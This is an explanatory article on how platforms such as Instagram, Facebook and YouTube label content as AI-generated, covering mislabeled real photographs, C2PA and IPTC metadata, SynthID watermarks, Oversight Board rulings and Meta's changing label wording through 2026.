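# Labeling Content as AI-Generated: Real Photographs Marked by Mistake, Unclear Categories, and Effects on Belief

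## What an AI label is and how content comes to carry one

An AI label is a notice that someone used AI to make or change a picture, video, recording or text. For its article *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024), the photography news site PetaPixel used an AI tool in Adobe Photoshop to remove one speck from a real photograph of the Galata Tower in Istanbul, then posted the picture to Instagram. Instagram labeled it "Made with AI".

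The tool had changed only a tiny patch of one wall, but a viewer who took the label literally would have thought the whole scene was AI-generated. The way a platform decides that AI was involved explains how this happens and why it is hard to prevent.

### Three routes to a label

A platform can learn of AI use from the creator's declaration, a marker in the file, or a detector that analyzes the content.

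Platforms set rules for what creators must declare. YouTube requires them to disclose realistic AI content, according to *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. The notice appears directly below the video player if AI generated or meaningfully altered photorealistic material. For animation and slight alterations, it appears in the expanded description, where fewer people will look. Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and Threads, has required a declaration for photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio since 2024, but still images are exempt, according to its help page.

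Instagram tightened its disclosure rules on 2 December 2026. Creators must now also declare photorealistic AI-generated images, and Instagram will not recommend realistic AI posts that lack the label (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Facebook is making the same change, and neither platform will require a label on images with minimal edits (Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

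Declaration fails when creators don't disclose that they used AI, and it can fail even when they do, because a label added on one platform does not carry over to copies posted on another. In January 2026, after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a video of Venezuelans crying and hugging gained more than 4.5 million views on Instagram as real footage of the celebrations. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced it to TikTok, where its creator had labeled it as AI-generated.

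A marker is a machine-readable sign of AI use inside the file, so in principle it doesn't depend on anyone honestly disclosing that use. Some markers are metadata, which is information stored with a file about how it was made and edited. The main industry standard for signed metadata is C2PA, which users see as Content Credentials. Others are invisible watermarks, such as the SynthID pattern that several Google AI products embed in the images they generate or alter.

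Meta's automatic labels depended on markers that AI companies put in their tools' output. According to WHYY's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook*, Meta planned in February 2024 to label images from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock once those companies added markers. Open-source image generators might never add them, and audio and video tools did not include them at the time.

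Markers can also be lost when a picture is copied. When PetaPixel copied its retouched picture into a new Photoshop document and saved it again, Instagram no longer applied the label. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes a photographer who ran pictures through an AI program that removes grain. Instagram labeled those files but not screenshots of the same pictures. Two nearly identical images can therefore be labeled differently because their files were produced differently.

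A detector is software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. When the creator says nothing and the file contains no marker, a detector is the only remaining basis for a label. In May 2026, YouTube began using what it calls "internal signals" to label videos. If a creator does not say whether a video involves AI, and YouTube's systems find significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds the label itself. YouTube did not explain in its announcement what the signals are.

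A creator who thinks YouTube's detector got it wrong can change the video's disclosure status. But the label is permanent if the video was made with YouTube's own AI tools or contains C2PA metadata indicating that it is fully AI-generated. In effect, YouTube treats either of these as proof that the label is correct.

### Two directions of error, and two kinds of false positive

A false negative is AI-generated content that carries no label, and a false positive is content wrongly labeled as AI-generated.

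One false negative was a fake video that a Facebook page posted in June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran. It appeared to show heavy destruction in the Israeli city of Haifa. The video drew more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but Meta neither reviewed nor labeled it. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, found that a video could get Meta's standard AI label only if the poster disclosed the AI use or staff escalated the post to Meta's content policy team. Staff seldom escalate posts this way. The Board called the system "overly dependent on self-disclosure".

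The term "false positive" covers two different mistakes. In a technical error, the platform applies the label even though nobody used AI, as could happen when a detector misreads an unusual but genuine photograph. In a category error, such as the Galata Tower picture, someone did use AI, so the platform's information is correct, but the label leads viewers to believe more than is true.

A label applied through a technical error can look the same as one triggered by an AI editing tool, and the person complaining may not know which has happened. In 2024 the photographer Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why a real photograph of Mount Fuji had a "Made with AI" label, writing, "I did not use generative AI, only Photoshop to clean up some spots." His message reads like a report of a technical error, but PetaPixel established that he had removed a trash bin with one of Photoshop's generative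 tools. Julien Cadot, a professional skater, found the same label on a video and could not say why. It may have been a technical error, or an editing step may have used AI without his noticing.

Technical errors and category errors need different remedies. Better detection reduces technical errors but not category errors, and it may add to the latter, since a system that catches every trace of AI will also catch every dust spot removed with AI. Category errors can be fixed only by changing what the label says or how much AI use should trigger it. *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Partnership on AI's summary of Meta's own case study, describes how Meta found that it was labeling content with minor AI edits as "Made with AI", which surprised many creators, and changed the wording to "AI info".

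Whether a label on a retouched photograph counts as a false positive depends on the label's words and on what people take them to mean. "AI info" on the Galata Tower picture would be accurate, strictly read. The landscape photographer Matt Suess got the older label on a sunrise over Utah's Canyonlands after the repair of one dust spot. He told the columnist Dave Lee that the label gives an ordinary person "the impression the whole thing was a prompt". If viewers draw the same conclusion from "AI info", the new wording has not corrected the category error.

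Labeling still produces errors in both directions. In September 2026 the Spanish news site Qué! reported in *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) that Instagram was labeling real photographs as AI while leaving synthetic content unlabeled. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Instagram conceded in its December announcement that "our systems may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, wrote that the wider enforcement would probably produce more false positives.

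Those mistakes can now reduce a photograph's audience, because Instagram limits the reach of any post it decides is undeclared AI content until the creator wins an appeal or adds an AI label. Instagram says the label itself does not reduce visibility. A photographer whose genuine picture is wrongly flagged therefore has some reason to accept a false label, which would leave the error in place and make it look as if the creator had confirmed it. It is unknown how many will do so, as the rule was only days old in early December 2026.

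### A real picture can mislead, and a fake one can accompany the truth

Even an error-free labeling system would answer only one of the questions a viewer might have. Authenticity is whether content is what it appears to be, for instance a real photograph of the scene shown. Veracity is whether the accompanying claim is true. The capture of Maduro produced clear examples of content that had one without the other.

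One widely shared picture showed a handcuffed man with a covered head in a car beside an American soldier, and the people who shared it said the man was Maduro. Misbar's *Fake and Misleading Images Claim to Show Venezuelan President Maduro’s Capture* (2026) found that it was a real photograph of the capture of the Iraqi president Saddam Hussein in 2003. No AI label belongs on that picture, and the absence of one would not have protected anyone from the false claim. Old video can mislead in the same way. Footage of people tearing down a Maduro poster circulated as a reaction to Maduro's capture, but Full Fact's *Viral video of protesters tearing down Maduro billboard is from 2024* traces it to protests in July 2024.

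The opposite case is an image of Maduro in custody, led away from a plane by people in military fatigues. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact concluded that it was AI-generated because Google's image search found the SynthID watermark in some versions and the real pictures of Maduro's arrival looked quite different. But US forces really had seized Maduro, so a viewer who came to believe that from the image would have been right. An AI label on the image would have been correct, but inferring from it that the capture never happened would have been a mistake.

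In its work for Facebook, Full Fact rated the generated image "altered" and the recycled video "missing context", findings that call for separate corrections. An AI label can convey only something like the "altered" rating.

Google has said that the watermark found in the Maduro image cannot show whether AI created a whole image or modified an existing one. Full Fact needed other evidence to reach its verdict, including the views of two forensic experts and an account on X that said it had made the picture with AI. A platform that checks only for the watermark would not have this evidence.

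### Why platforms label instead of removing

Meta used to delete deceptive AI video, and the argument for labeling it instead came largely from a case in which no one had used AI.

In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Joe Biden, edited to look as though he was groping his adult granddaughter. The original footage, from October 2022, showed him placing an "I Voted" sticker above her chest, at her instruction, and kissing her on the cheek. The edit looped the moment of contact, and the caption called Biden a pedophile. Meta left the post up because its rule on manipulated media banned a video only if AI had created or altered it and it showed people saying words they had not said, and the clip met neither condition.

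The Oversight Board upheld that decision on 5 February 2024, in *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024), but criticized the rule behind it. Its co-chair Michael McConnell said in the Board's press release that the policy "makes little sense". The Board recommended that Meta stop removing manipulated media that breaks no other rule, and instead label it to indicate that it "is significantly altered and may mislead".

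The Board's main reason comes from human-rights law. It applies a test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, under which a restriction on speech must be clear, serve a legitimate aim, and be the least intrusive means that works. Preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate aim under that test, but protecting the right to vote is. Deletion fails the test when a notice would prevent the harm, because the notice is less intrusive. The Board added that removing content can cause distrust and accusations of a cover-up.

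The Board also relied on the distinction between whether a clip is authentic and whether what it says is true. A label can give context about how someone made a clip "without opining on its underlying substance", so a moderator need not decide whether a political accusation is fair. The Board thought this left less room for bias against particular viewpoints.

The remaining reason was scale. Meta's outside fact-checkers are few, their coverage varies by language, and they look first at what is spreading. The post had about 30 views and never reached them. The fact-checkers had rated other posts with the same video, but each rating covered the video together with its caption, so it did not apply to this one. The Board therefore wanted the label attached to the media file itself, so that every identical copy would carry it.

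Some members dissented, holding that false video evidence of a serious crime is not protected speech and that milder measures would not prevent the damage. The majority's case also has a weak point, because labeling lets a platform avoid judging a post's substance only if the platform identifies its origin correctly. The Board doubted that platforms could reliably tell AI content from other content at scale, which is partly why it wanted the rule to cover alteration by any method.

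Meta accepted the recommendations, and the Oversight Board welcomed this in *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. But Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) summarizes the Board's advice as being to label "AI-altered media that could mislead", which is narrower than what the Board had asked for. The labels that began in May 2024 depended on AI markers in images or on the poster's disclosure. The looped Biden clip contained no AI marker, so unless its poster made a disclosure, it could get a notice only through a separate "High Risk" label. Meta keeps that label for content likely to deceive the public on important matters, and in 2026 the Board was still urging Meta to use it far more often.

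The Board had also advised Meta not to label photographs yet. It feared that if Meta labeled only a small share of manipulated pictures, people would trust the rest too readily, a worry related to the implied truth effect. But still images were the only medium in which AI companies had begun to embed markers, so Meta's automatic labels started with them. By the end of May 2024, Yan and other photographers were asking why their pictures were labeled.

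## How a small edit marks a real photograph as AI

The complaints of May 2024 began with metadata that editing software writes into image files. After a generative edit, Photoshop adds a marker that combines a vocabulary from IPTC, a standards body for the news media, with a signed edit history in the C2PA format.

### The vocabulary for a picture's origin

IPTC maintains a list of digital source types, which are values that software can place in a file to show how the picture came about. These entries, from the list as IPTC (2024) published it, bear on a retouched photograph:

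| Value in the file | IPTC's name for it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| digitalCapture | Digital capture sampled from real life | A digital camera or recorder captured a real scene |
| computationalCapture | Multi-frame computational capture | A device merged several frames of a real scene, using signal processing or non-generative AI |
| humanEdits | Human-edited media | A person corrected or enhanced the picture with non-generative tools |
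| algorithmicallyEnhanced | Algorithmically-altered media | An algorithm changed the picture but not its main content, as in sharpening or noise reduction |
| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Edited using Generative AI | A generative model corrected, enhanced or added to the picture |
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | Created using Generative AI | A model trained on captured content made the picture |

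The dividing line is whether a tool is generative. A phone that merges several exposures with non-generative AI still produces a capture.

IPTC's values don't show how much of a picture was edited. IPTC once had a separate entry for "minor human edits", such as retouching a magazine photograph, but it retired that entry and has never had an equivalent for minor AI edits. It created the "Edited using Generative AI" value in 2023 under the name "Composite with Trained Algorithmic Media". IPTC's *New Digital Source Type term added* explains that the value was for inpainting, where a model fills in part of a picture, and outpainting, where a model extends a picture past its edges. The example was Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, which an artist had extended with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E, but a photograph with one speck removed by AI now gets the same value.

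### The signed history

C2PA stores the source type in a longer record called the manifest. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a manifest consists of assertions, which are statements about the file, and a claim that refers to all of them. The software signs the claim with a private key, so later tampering with the record is detectable. One assertion must contain a hash, a short code computed from the file's data, which ties the manifest to that file.

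Another assertion lists actions, and the first must be either "created" or "opened". "Created" means the software made something new, as when a model turns a text prompt into an image. "Opened" means someone started from an existing picture, and the entry links to that original as the parent. Later actions follow, each with a time, software name and source type if the software supplies them. C2PA gives the example of a newspaper editor who crops a photojournalist's picture and darkens its edges. The manifest then lists "opened", followed by the crop and the darkening.

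The opening action matters because the source type alone does not always distinguish a retouched photograph from a fully generated image. In C2PA's sample manifest for a picture from which AI removed a tree, the edit has the source type for AI editing. But in its sample for an existing picture that AI enhanced, the enhancement has the source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia, which C2PA defines as the value for pure AI output. That value describes the material the model added, and only the "opened" entry above it shows that the picture already existed. A program that only searched the file for trainedAlgorithmicMedia would mistake the enhanced photograph for a synthetic one.

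### One speck, removed in two ways

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that does not support C2PA, then removes a speck of dust in Photoshop with the Spot Healing Brush, which covers the speck using the surrounding image. *AI Tool Guidelines* (2025), which the Canadian photographers' association CAPA wrote for its members, lists this brush among the tools that add no Content Credentials. The exported file has the usual camera data and no sign of AI.

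The photographer then goes back to the original and removes the speck with Generative Fill, which has Adobe's Firefly model produce new pixels for the selected spot. A user on Adobe's forum, in the thread *Generative AI and metadata*, printed out what Photoshop had added to a file after a generative edit. Set against the healed copy, the result looks like this:

| Field | Healing brush | Generative Fill |
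|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | none | present |
| Action | none | c2pa.edited |
| Software agent | none | Adobe Firefly |
| Digital source type | none | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia |
| Hash of the file's data | none | present |

A viewer might not be able to tell the two pictures apart. The software agent and source type fields mark the Generative Fill copy as AI regardless of the speck's size.

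The hand-retouched copy could also have had a manifest. The C2PA format has an action for brushwork and can use IPTC's value for human edits. But Adobe generally makes Content Credentials optional and applies them automatically only to generated content, so most photographers who retouch by hand export files with no edit history.

The format can record conventional edits in detail. Bray (2025), in slides for IPTC, shows the manifest data of a photograph edited in Adobe Lightroom, which lists an exposure setting of 60, a sharpness setting of 52 and a rotated crop. The forum printout gives no comparable number for the generative edit.

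Users also report that the marker remains after the AI edit is removed. In another thread on Adobe's forum, *Meta tags images as made with AI if you use Gen Fill*, one user suggests testing this by making a single stroke with the Remove tool in its generative mode, undoing it and exporting the picture. The user says the export window still shows a notice that Photoshop will attach a Content Credential. Another user replied in December 2024 that this bug had been there "since day one". In *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* (2026), someone complained that Firefly was now listed on every export whether or not AI was involved. An experienced forum member replied in June 2026 that the mark stays even if the user later deletes the generated part. Adobe may dispute these accounts, but if they are right, a file can be marked as AI-edited when none of its pixels came from a model.

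A photographer can also use generative AI without noticing when using the Remove tool, because the brushstroke is the same whether generative AI is on or off. According to CAPA's list, the tool adds Content Credentials when set to "Auto" or "Generative AI on", but not when generative AI is off.

### PetaPixel's tests in 2024

In its experiment on the Galata Tower picture, PetaPixel also removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, the Clone Stamp and Content-Aware Fill, an older Photoshop feature. The retouched wall looked the same each time, and Instagram applied no label.

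A month later, PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024) reported on a wider set of tools. Generative Fill again triggered the label, both when it removed a speck from a beach scene shot on 35mm film and when it replaced a dog with a kitten. Generative Expand, which adds new scenery around a photograph, also triggered it.

Photoshop's Sky Replacement, Neural Filters, AI noise reduction and Super Resolution did not trigger the label. These features use Sensei, an older family of Adobe AI. A photographer could replace the sky in a city photo without getting a label, but would get one for using Generative Fill to remove a speck from the real sky.

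PetaPixel erased a whole lamppost with Lightroom's Generative Remove, which uses the same Firefly technology as Generative Fill, but Instagram did not label the photo. The file contained the word "firefly" in a field describing the fill method, but it had no C2PA data. This suggests that Instagram was looking for that data and could not detect the edit independently.

Pictures generated with DALL·E, Firefly and Meta's own tool received the label, but one generated with the online version of Stable Diffusion did not.

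PetaPixel tried only one or two pictures per tool, and Meta had not explained its method, so the results show little beyond what Instagram did in June 2024. Some are now out of date. Adobe told PetaPixel that Generative Remove would get Content Credentials once it left early access, and by September 2025 CAPA listed it among the tools that add them when the user selects generative AI. CAPA still listed Sky Replacement among the tools that add none.

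Software makers differ on which edits to mark as AI. Adobe's AI noise reduction did not trigger Instagram's label, but the photographer mentioned earlier got the label after removing grain with an AI program. Meta warns that a photo may have a signal even if an editing tool used AI only to change its size or color.

### What editing apps record in 2026

Adobe now attaches C2PA metadata automatically whenever someone uses a qualifying generative tool, and users cannot turn it off. Adobe attributes the change to new transparency laws in California and the European Union. As recently as March 2026, users in the forum thread *Will Content Credentials ever be optional* disagreed about whether a picture edited with Generative Fill could still be exported from Photoshop without the metadata. The metadata may include the application, the AI model, the time of use, an identifier, and whether the model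 generated the whole picture or modified an existing one. Adobe exempts what it calls traditional AI-powered features. It adds no visible label and lets platforms decide what to show viewers.

If a photo already has Content Credentials, Google Photos adds every later edit to its history, whether the user crops the photo or removes an object with Magic Eraser. If the photo has none, Google Photos creates them only when the user saves an AI edit. A snapshot from an older camera therefore gets no credentials when the user crops it, but erasing a passer-by with AI gives it a signed record with the summary "Edited with AI tools". For some files from other companies' apps, the summary is "May have been edited by AI tools" because the record does not show whether an edit used AI.

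Google's Pixel 10 phone avoids part of this imbalance by adding a source type to every picture it takes, which IPTC noted with approval. Many C2PA tools add one only to AI content. On the Pixel 10, an untouched photo gets the value for computational capture, and a photo altered with the phone's AI tools gets "Edited using Generative AI". The phone writes the value only to the C2PA manifest, so software that reads just the ordinary IPTC fields will miss it.

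Apple records AI edits in ordinary metadata. In iOS 18, its Clean Up tool, which removes objects from photos, wrote "Apple Photos Clean Up" in the file's credit field. At Apple's *Camera and Photo Technologies Group Lab* (2026), someone asked whether iOS 27 would add metadata or Content Credentials to pictures changed with Clean Up or Reframe, which shifts a photo's perspective. An engineer replied that the system updates the IPTC and Exif data to match the AI edit, and did not mention C2PA. The Photos app shows the edit in its information panel. Apple (2026) also announced that photos adjusted with its AI tools would receive a hidden SynthID watermark.

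Samsung has added Content Credentials to the Gallery app on its phones, starting with the Galaxy S25, and SamMobile (2025) reported that these credentials list the AI edits made in the app. The phones also watermark pictures edited with a feature called Photo Assist. According to *Photo Assist*, a guide on Samsung's community site, the mark is there "to indicate that it was created by generative AI". That description is wrong for a holiday photo with a stranger removed, and the phone applies it before any platform has read the file.

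### Recording how much changed

A C2PA action can record which part of a file was edited. Its "changes" field can outline the affected area of a picture as a rectangle, circle or polygon. In C2PA's example, the tree mentioned above, the manifest gives the position of a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high, which an app could draw over the picture for viewers. The rectangle would cover about 0.7 percent of a 24-megapixel photograph. The same field can mark a few seconds of audio or particular paragraphs of a document.

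C2PA recommends recording which part of an image was edited but does not require it, because some editing tools do not work within clearly defined regions. Adobe's list of what its automatic metadata may contain does not mention the location or size of a change either. A platform that receives a file without these details can tell that someone edited the photograph with a generative model, but not whether the edit changed a speck or half the scene.

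Considering the size of the edited area would help avoid labeling a photograph as AI because someone removed dust specks, but size is a crude guide to an edit's importance. Erasing one face from a crowd can change fewer pixels than cleaning up a sky. Which edits should require a label is a separate question.

### Invisible watermarks on partly edited pictures

A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it fails in different ways from metadata. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network adds a faint pattern to the finished image and another checks for it. The designers wanted the pattern to survive everyday changes such as compression and simple geometric adjustments. The pattern can also hold a short hidden message, called the payload, which could in principle distinguish an edited photograph from a generated image, though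 the watermark in the Maduro picture could not.

An edit can be too small for a watermark to mark. In 2025, Google Photos began to watermark pictures altered with Reimagine, a feature that changes part of a photo from a text prompt. According to Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025), the system might be unable to label or detect some edits, such as a new color for a small flower in the background. Metadata, by contrast, treats that edit the same way as a new background.

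Another option is to watermark only the edited area, which would show where AI was used. *What Breaks Local Watermarks* (2026) tests watermarks that cover part of an image. Software recovered the hidden message better from larger regions, so very small edits would be harder to mark this way. A later AI edit elsewhere in the image could also make the message unreadable, even when the edit barely overlapped the watermark or was far from it. When the researchers restored the original pixels outside the edited area, the message became readable again.

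Some inpainting tools pass the entire picture through the model and rebuild it, which slightly changes pixels everywhere even though the scene looks the same. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found the same side effect in models that edit a compressed version of the image. A photographer who says that AI changed only one speck is then right about what the picture shows but may be wrong about the pixel values, unless the app copies the original pixels back around the speck. These changes can also affect the results of AI-image detectors.

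### How markers disappear

Metadata is stored separately from the picture, and many ordinary operations do not carry it over. A screenshot has none of the original file's metadata. Copying a picture into a blank Photoshop document, as PetaPixel did with a photo of the Galata Tower, has a similar effect. PetaPixel also took a screenshot of an image from Meta's AI generator. Instagram had labeled the original but did not label the screenshot, although Meta's visible AI mark was still on it.

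Platforms and publishers also remove metadata. C2PA's guidance for software developers notes that social networks often strip or corrupt it when they make resized copies, and that many news publishers, including the *New York Times*, have removed it from their images. A platform that keeps the manifest but resizes the picture must also add a new, signed entry for the change. Otherwise the record will fail the check, because its hash matches one exact file. The older IPTC fields have no such protection, and Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* warns that people can edit or remove them.

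C2PA proposes that creators store a copy of the manifest in an online repository and put an identifier into the picture as an invisible watermark. Someone who finds a copy of the picture without its manifest can then extract the identifier and look up the manifest. If there is no watermark, software can compute a fingerprint of the picture's appearance and search for a match. Fingerprints also match similar pictures, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. The method depends on creators choosing to store their manifests, which someone who wants to hide the use of AI will not do.

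A photographer who fixes a speck in Photoshop and uploads the exported file leaves the marker intact, but someone passing off a synthetic scene as real can avoid it by taking a screenshot or using a generator that adds no metadata. A missing marker is therefore poor evidence that a picture is free of AI.

PetaPixel suggested that platforms instead look for proof that a photograph is unedited and label those pictures as authentic. The Pixel 10's capture record is a step in that direction. Stripping the metadata from a fake would then not help a deceiver, because a picture without a record would not get the authentic label. But a screenshot would also remove the proof from a real photograph, and most cameras and phones now in use don't attach such a record.

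## How platforms turn markers into labels, and why they keep changing them

A marker affects viewers only after a platform reads it and decides what to show them. The platform must choose which markers trigger a label, how to word the label, where to put it, and whether the label affects how many people see the post. Meta has changed all of these since May 2024, usually to fix a problem with the previous version.

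Meta's original plan was narrow. In early 2024 it said it was building tools to find the "AI generated" information in the C2PA and IPTC standards, in a statement that IPTC quoted. Both standards can also record that someone edited a real photograph with a generative model. That May, Meta began putting the label "Made with AI" on both AI-generated pictures and real photographs edited this way.

### "Made with AI", May 2024

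Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, responded to the complaints by saying that Instagram was only following the marks it found in the files. "People are doing benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI," he said in a reply quoted in TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*.

He was right about the mechanism but left out Meta's choice to treat retouched and generated pictures alike. The two already had different source types, so Meta could have treated them differently from the start, but it began to do so only in September.

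Instagram put its "Made with AI" label on a picture of a basketball game that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, had taken on film some forty years earlier. According to The Verge, Souza suspected that Adobe's crop tool, or flattening the image's layers before saving, had triggered the label. Photoshop's crop tool can fill new space at a picture's edges with Generative Expand, which does trigger the label, but nobody established whether that happened here.

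Souza also complained to the news site TechCrunch that Instagram had practically forced the label on him, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. Instagram relied on the file rather than on Souza, who had taken the picture.

Other photographers couldn't predict when the label would appear. Instagram said only that it used "industry-standard indicators", PetaPixel reported. Some people found that Generative Fill triggered the label and others found that it did not, possibly because copying or exporting a file in a different way can remove the marker. Accurate or not, the label also upset photographers because many of them associate generative AI with companies that train models on their work without permission, according to PetaPixel's *Meta is ‘Evaluating’ After Backlash Against Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tags* (2024). Meta told the site in late June that it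 was taking the feedback into account.

### "AI info", July 2024

On 1 July, Meta changed its label from "Made with AI" to "AI info" so that viewers would stop mistaking retouched photographs for entirely synthetic ones.

Meta changed little else. The Verge reported that viewers who tapped the new label got the same explanation as before, that it could apply both to fully generated images and to images edited with AI tools. Meta also didn't change which pictures got the label. PetaPixel objected in *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* that a photographer using Photoshop therefore still got the same notice as someone using an image generator.

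"AI info" is so vague that it is hard to call false. But the new wording also replaced "Made with AI" on wholly generated pictures, which the old label had described clearly and correctly. The change reduced the harm of Meta's false positives, but it also made the correct labels less informative.

Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials, told The Verge that platforms should instead describe an image as made with AI only when it is "wholly AI generated". He argued that millions of people use AI for the same cosmetic improvements they used to make without it. Adobe had an interest in this rule, since it sells the tools and its customers were the ones complaining, but the argument is a good one for edits like removing dust specks. It is weaker when someone uses AI to add a gun to a real photograph of a protest, because that image isn't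 wholly generated and would also go without the label.

### Edited pictures move to the menu, September 2024

In September Meta moved the "AI info" label off a post and into its menu if it detected that someone had only edited the content with AI tools. Content generated by AI tools kept the visible label. Meta also began to show whether a label came from a marker or from the creator's disclosure.

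This was the first revision to address the category error directly. Under the new rule, a photograph with one speck removed by Generative Fill would appear without a label suggesting that AI had made the scene. Meta's help page still described this rule in early 2026.

Meta said the change would make labels "better reflect the extent of AI used in content", but this overstates it, because the rule only separates generated content from edited content, however much the edit changed. The protest photograph with the added gun has the same source type as the photograph with the missing speck, so both notices go into the menu. Viewers of the altered protest photograph see no label on the post itself unless the creator declares the edit or Meta's staff step in. The change reduced false positives but increased false negatives.

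For advertisements, Meta does consider how much the image changed. It labels images that advertisers create or "materially" edit with Meta's generative features. Generating a new background counts as a material edit, while resizing and color correction do not. Meta can apply this rule because it runs the editing tool and knows which feature the advertiser used. For a photograph edited in Photoshop, it usually has only the marker as evidence.

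Meta had meanwhile gained some influence over what files record. In 2024 it joined the C2PA steering committee, alongside Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, according to the Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee*.

### How often viewers open the explanation

Each of these Meta labels showed a few words, and people had to tap to read the explanation. Meta has released one set of figures that shows how often people tap. It counted a view each time an app displayed the "AI info" label, and an action each time someone interacted with the label, such as by clicking to learn more. The figures cover 1 to 29 October 2024, just after the September change, and exclude ads, except for a small number of boosted Facebook posts. The last two rows of this table are calculated from Meta's rounded numbers.

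| | Facebook | Instagram | Threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled items with views | over 360 million | over 330 million | over 730,000 |
| Labeled items with taps | nearly 6 million | over 13 million | nearly 70,000 |
| Label views | over 380 billion | over 1 trillion | over 150 million |
| Taps on the label | over 26 million | over 60 million | over 480,000 |
| Taps per 100,000 views | about 7 | about 6 | about 320 |
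| Share of items with any tap | about 2% | about 4% | about 10% |

Meta reported "notable user engagement" with its AI labels. On Instagram, people tapped a label about once every 17,000 views. The average labeled item there had about 3,000 views, which works out to one tap for every five or six items, and about 96 percent of items got none. People on Threads tapped about fifty times as often, and Meta does not explain why, but Threads accounted for only about one in 10,000 label views across the three apps.

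The rate probably understates how many people know what the label means. Meta counts a view when the label appears on a screen, even if no one notices it. Someone who has read the explanation once might also scroll past hundreds of labels without needing to read it again.

A photographer whose picture is mislabeled worries about whether viewers will learn that it is real. Hardly any of them will open the explanation, and those who do will find a general notice that AI may have created or modified the content. They won't learn that AI only removed one speck.

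A platform therefore can't count on the explanation to correct a misleading label, because in practice people read only the label itself. Meta was right to change its label's wording in July 2024. It is also doubtful that many people see a label inside a menu, since they must open the menu before they know there is anything to read. Meta gave no separate figures for menu labels, and it warned that its count might miss some content edited with AI.

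Photographers dominated the public argument over the labels, but the rule also affected a large amount of video. Over 220 million of the labeled items on Instagram were reels, its short videos, and nearly 140 million were ordinary posts, although Meta counts a reel that is also a post in both totals.

### Pressure for more labels, 2025 and 2026

After September 2024, more of the criticism came from people who thought Meta labeled too little. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third.

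Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos it made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. It again found the results inconsistent and often poor, even on LinkedIn and Pinterest, which did best. This was partly because platforms look for markers in different places. Instagram recognized some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. IPTC inferred that those three were not reading the ordinary metadata field where Meta's generator records AI use.

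In the same month, the Oversight Board ruled on the fake Haifa video and demanded more labeling. EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the Board as writing that Meta "must do more to address the proliferation of deceptive AI-generated content".

Instagram first responded with a voluntary label. By May 2026, according to Social Media Today, people who regularly use AI could turn on an "AI creator" label for their whole account, and it would appear on their profile and posts. Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All* argued that creators gained nothing by using the label and lost nothing by leaving it off, so the people most likely to deceive others had no reason to adopt it. Fstoppers also called the "AI info" tag vague and complained that it was still being applied to lightly edited real photographs.

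On 31 August 2026 Instagram renamed the account label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people without using it, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). The rule concerned whether the person behind an account exists, so it posed little risk to ordinary photographers. But it established reduced reach as the penalty, which Instagram would soon apply to single posts.

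### "AI content" and the errors of September 2026

At about this time, the label on individual posts changed from "AI info" to "AI content". The change probably reached users during August 2026, perhaps not all of them at once. Instagram still used "AI info" in May, and Android Central's *Is it AI?* used the old name on 31 August, but by 4 September the technology site The Verge was reporting on weeks of complaints about a label that read "AI Content".

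Meta's reason for the change isn't clear either. The change would fit the criticism that "AI info" was vague, and it came close to the plainer name for AI-generated profiles. But "AI content" is a stronger description of a picture than "AI info", and closer to the "Made with AI" label that Meta had abandoned two years earlier. A mistaken "AI content" label misleads people more than a mistaken "AI info" label would have in 2025.

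Users said Meta was automatically applying the label to images they had neither created nor edited with generative AI, according to the opening of The Verge's report as carried in AInauten's *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)*. A summary of the same report, gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), lists the background remover in Canva, a popular design app, as one trigger. The tool cuts a subject out of a photograph by removing everything around it, which the summary describes as a long-established technique that doesn't involve generation.

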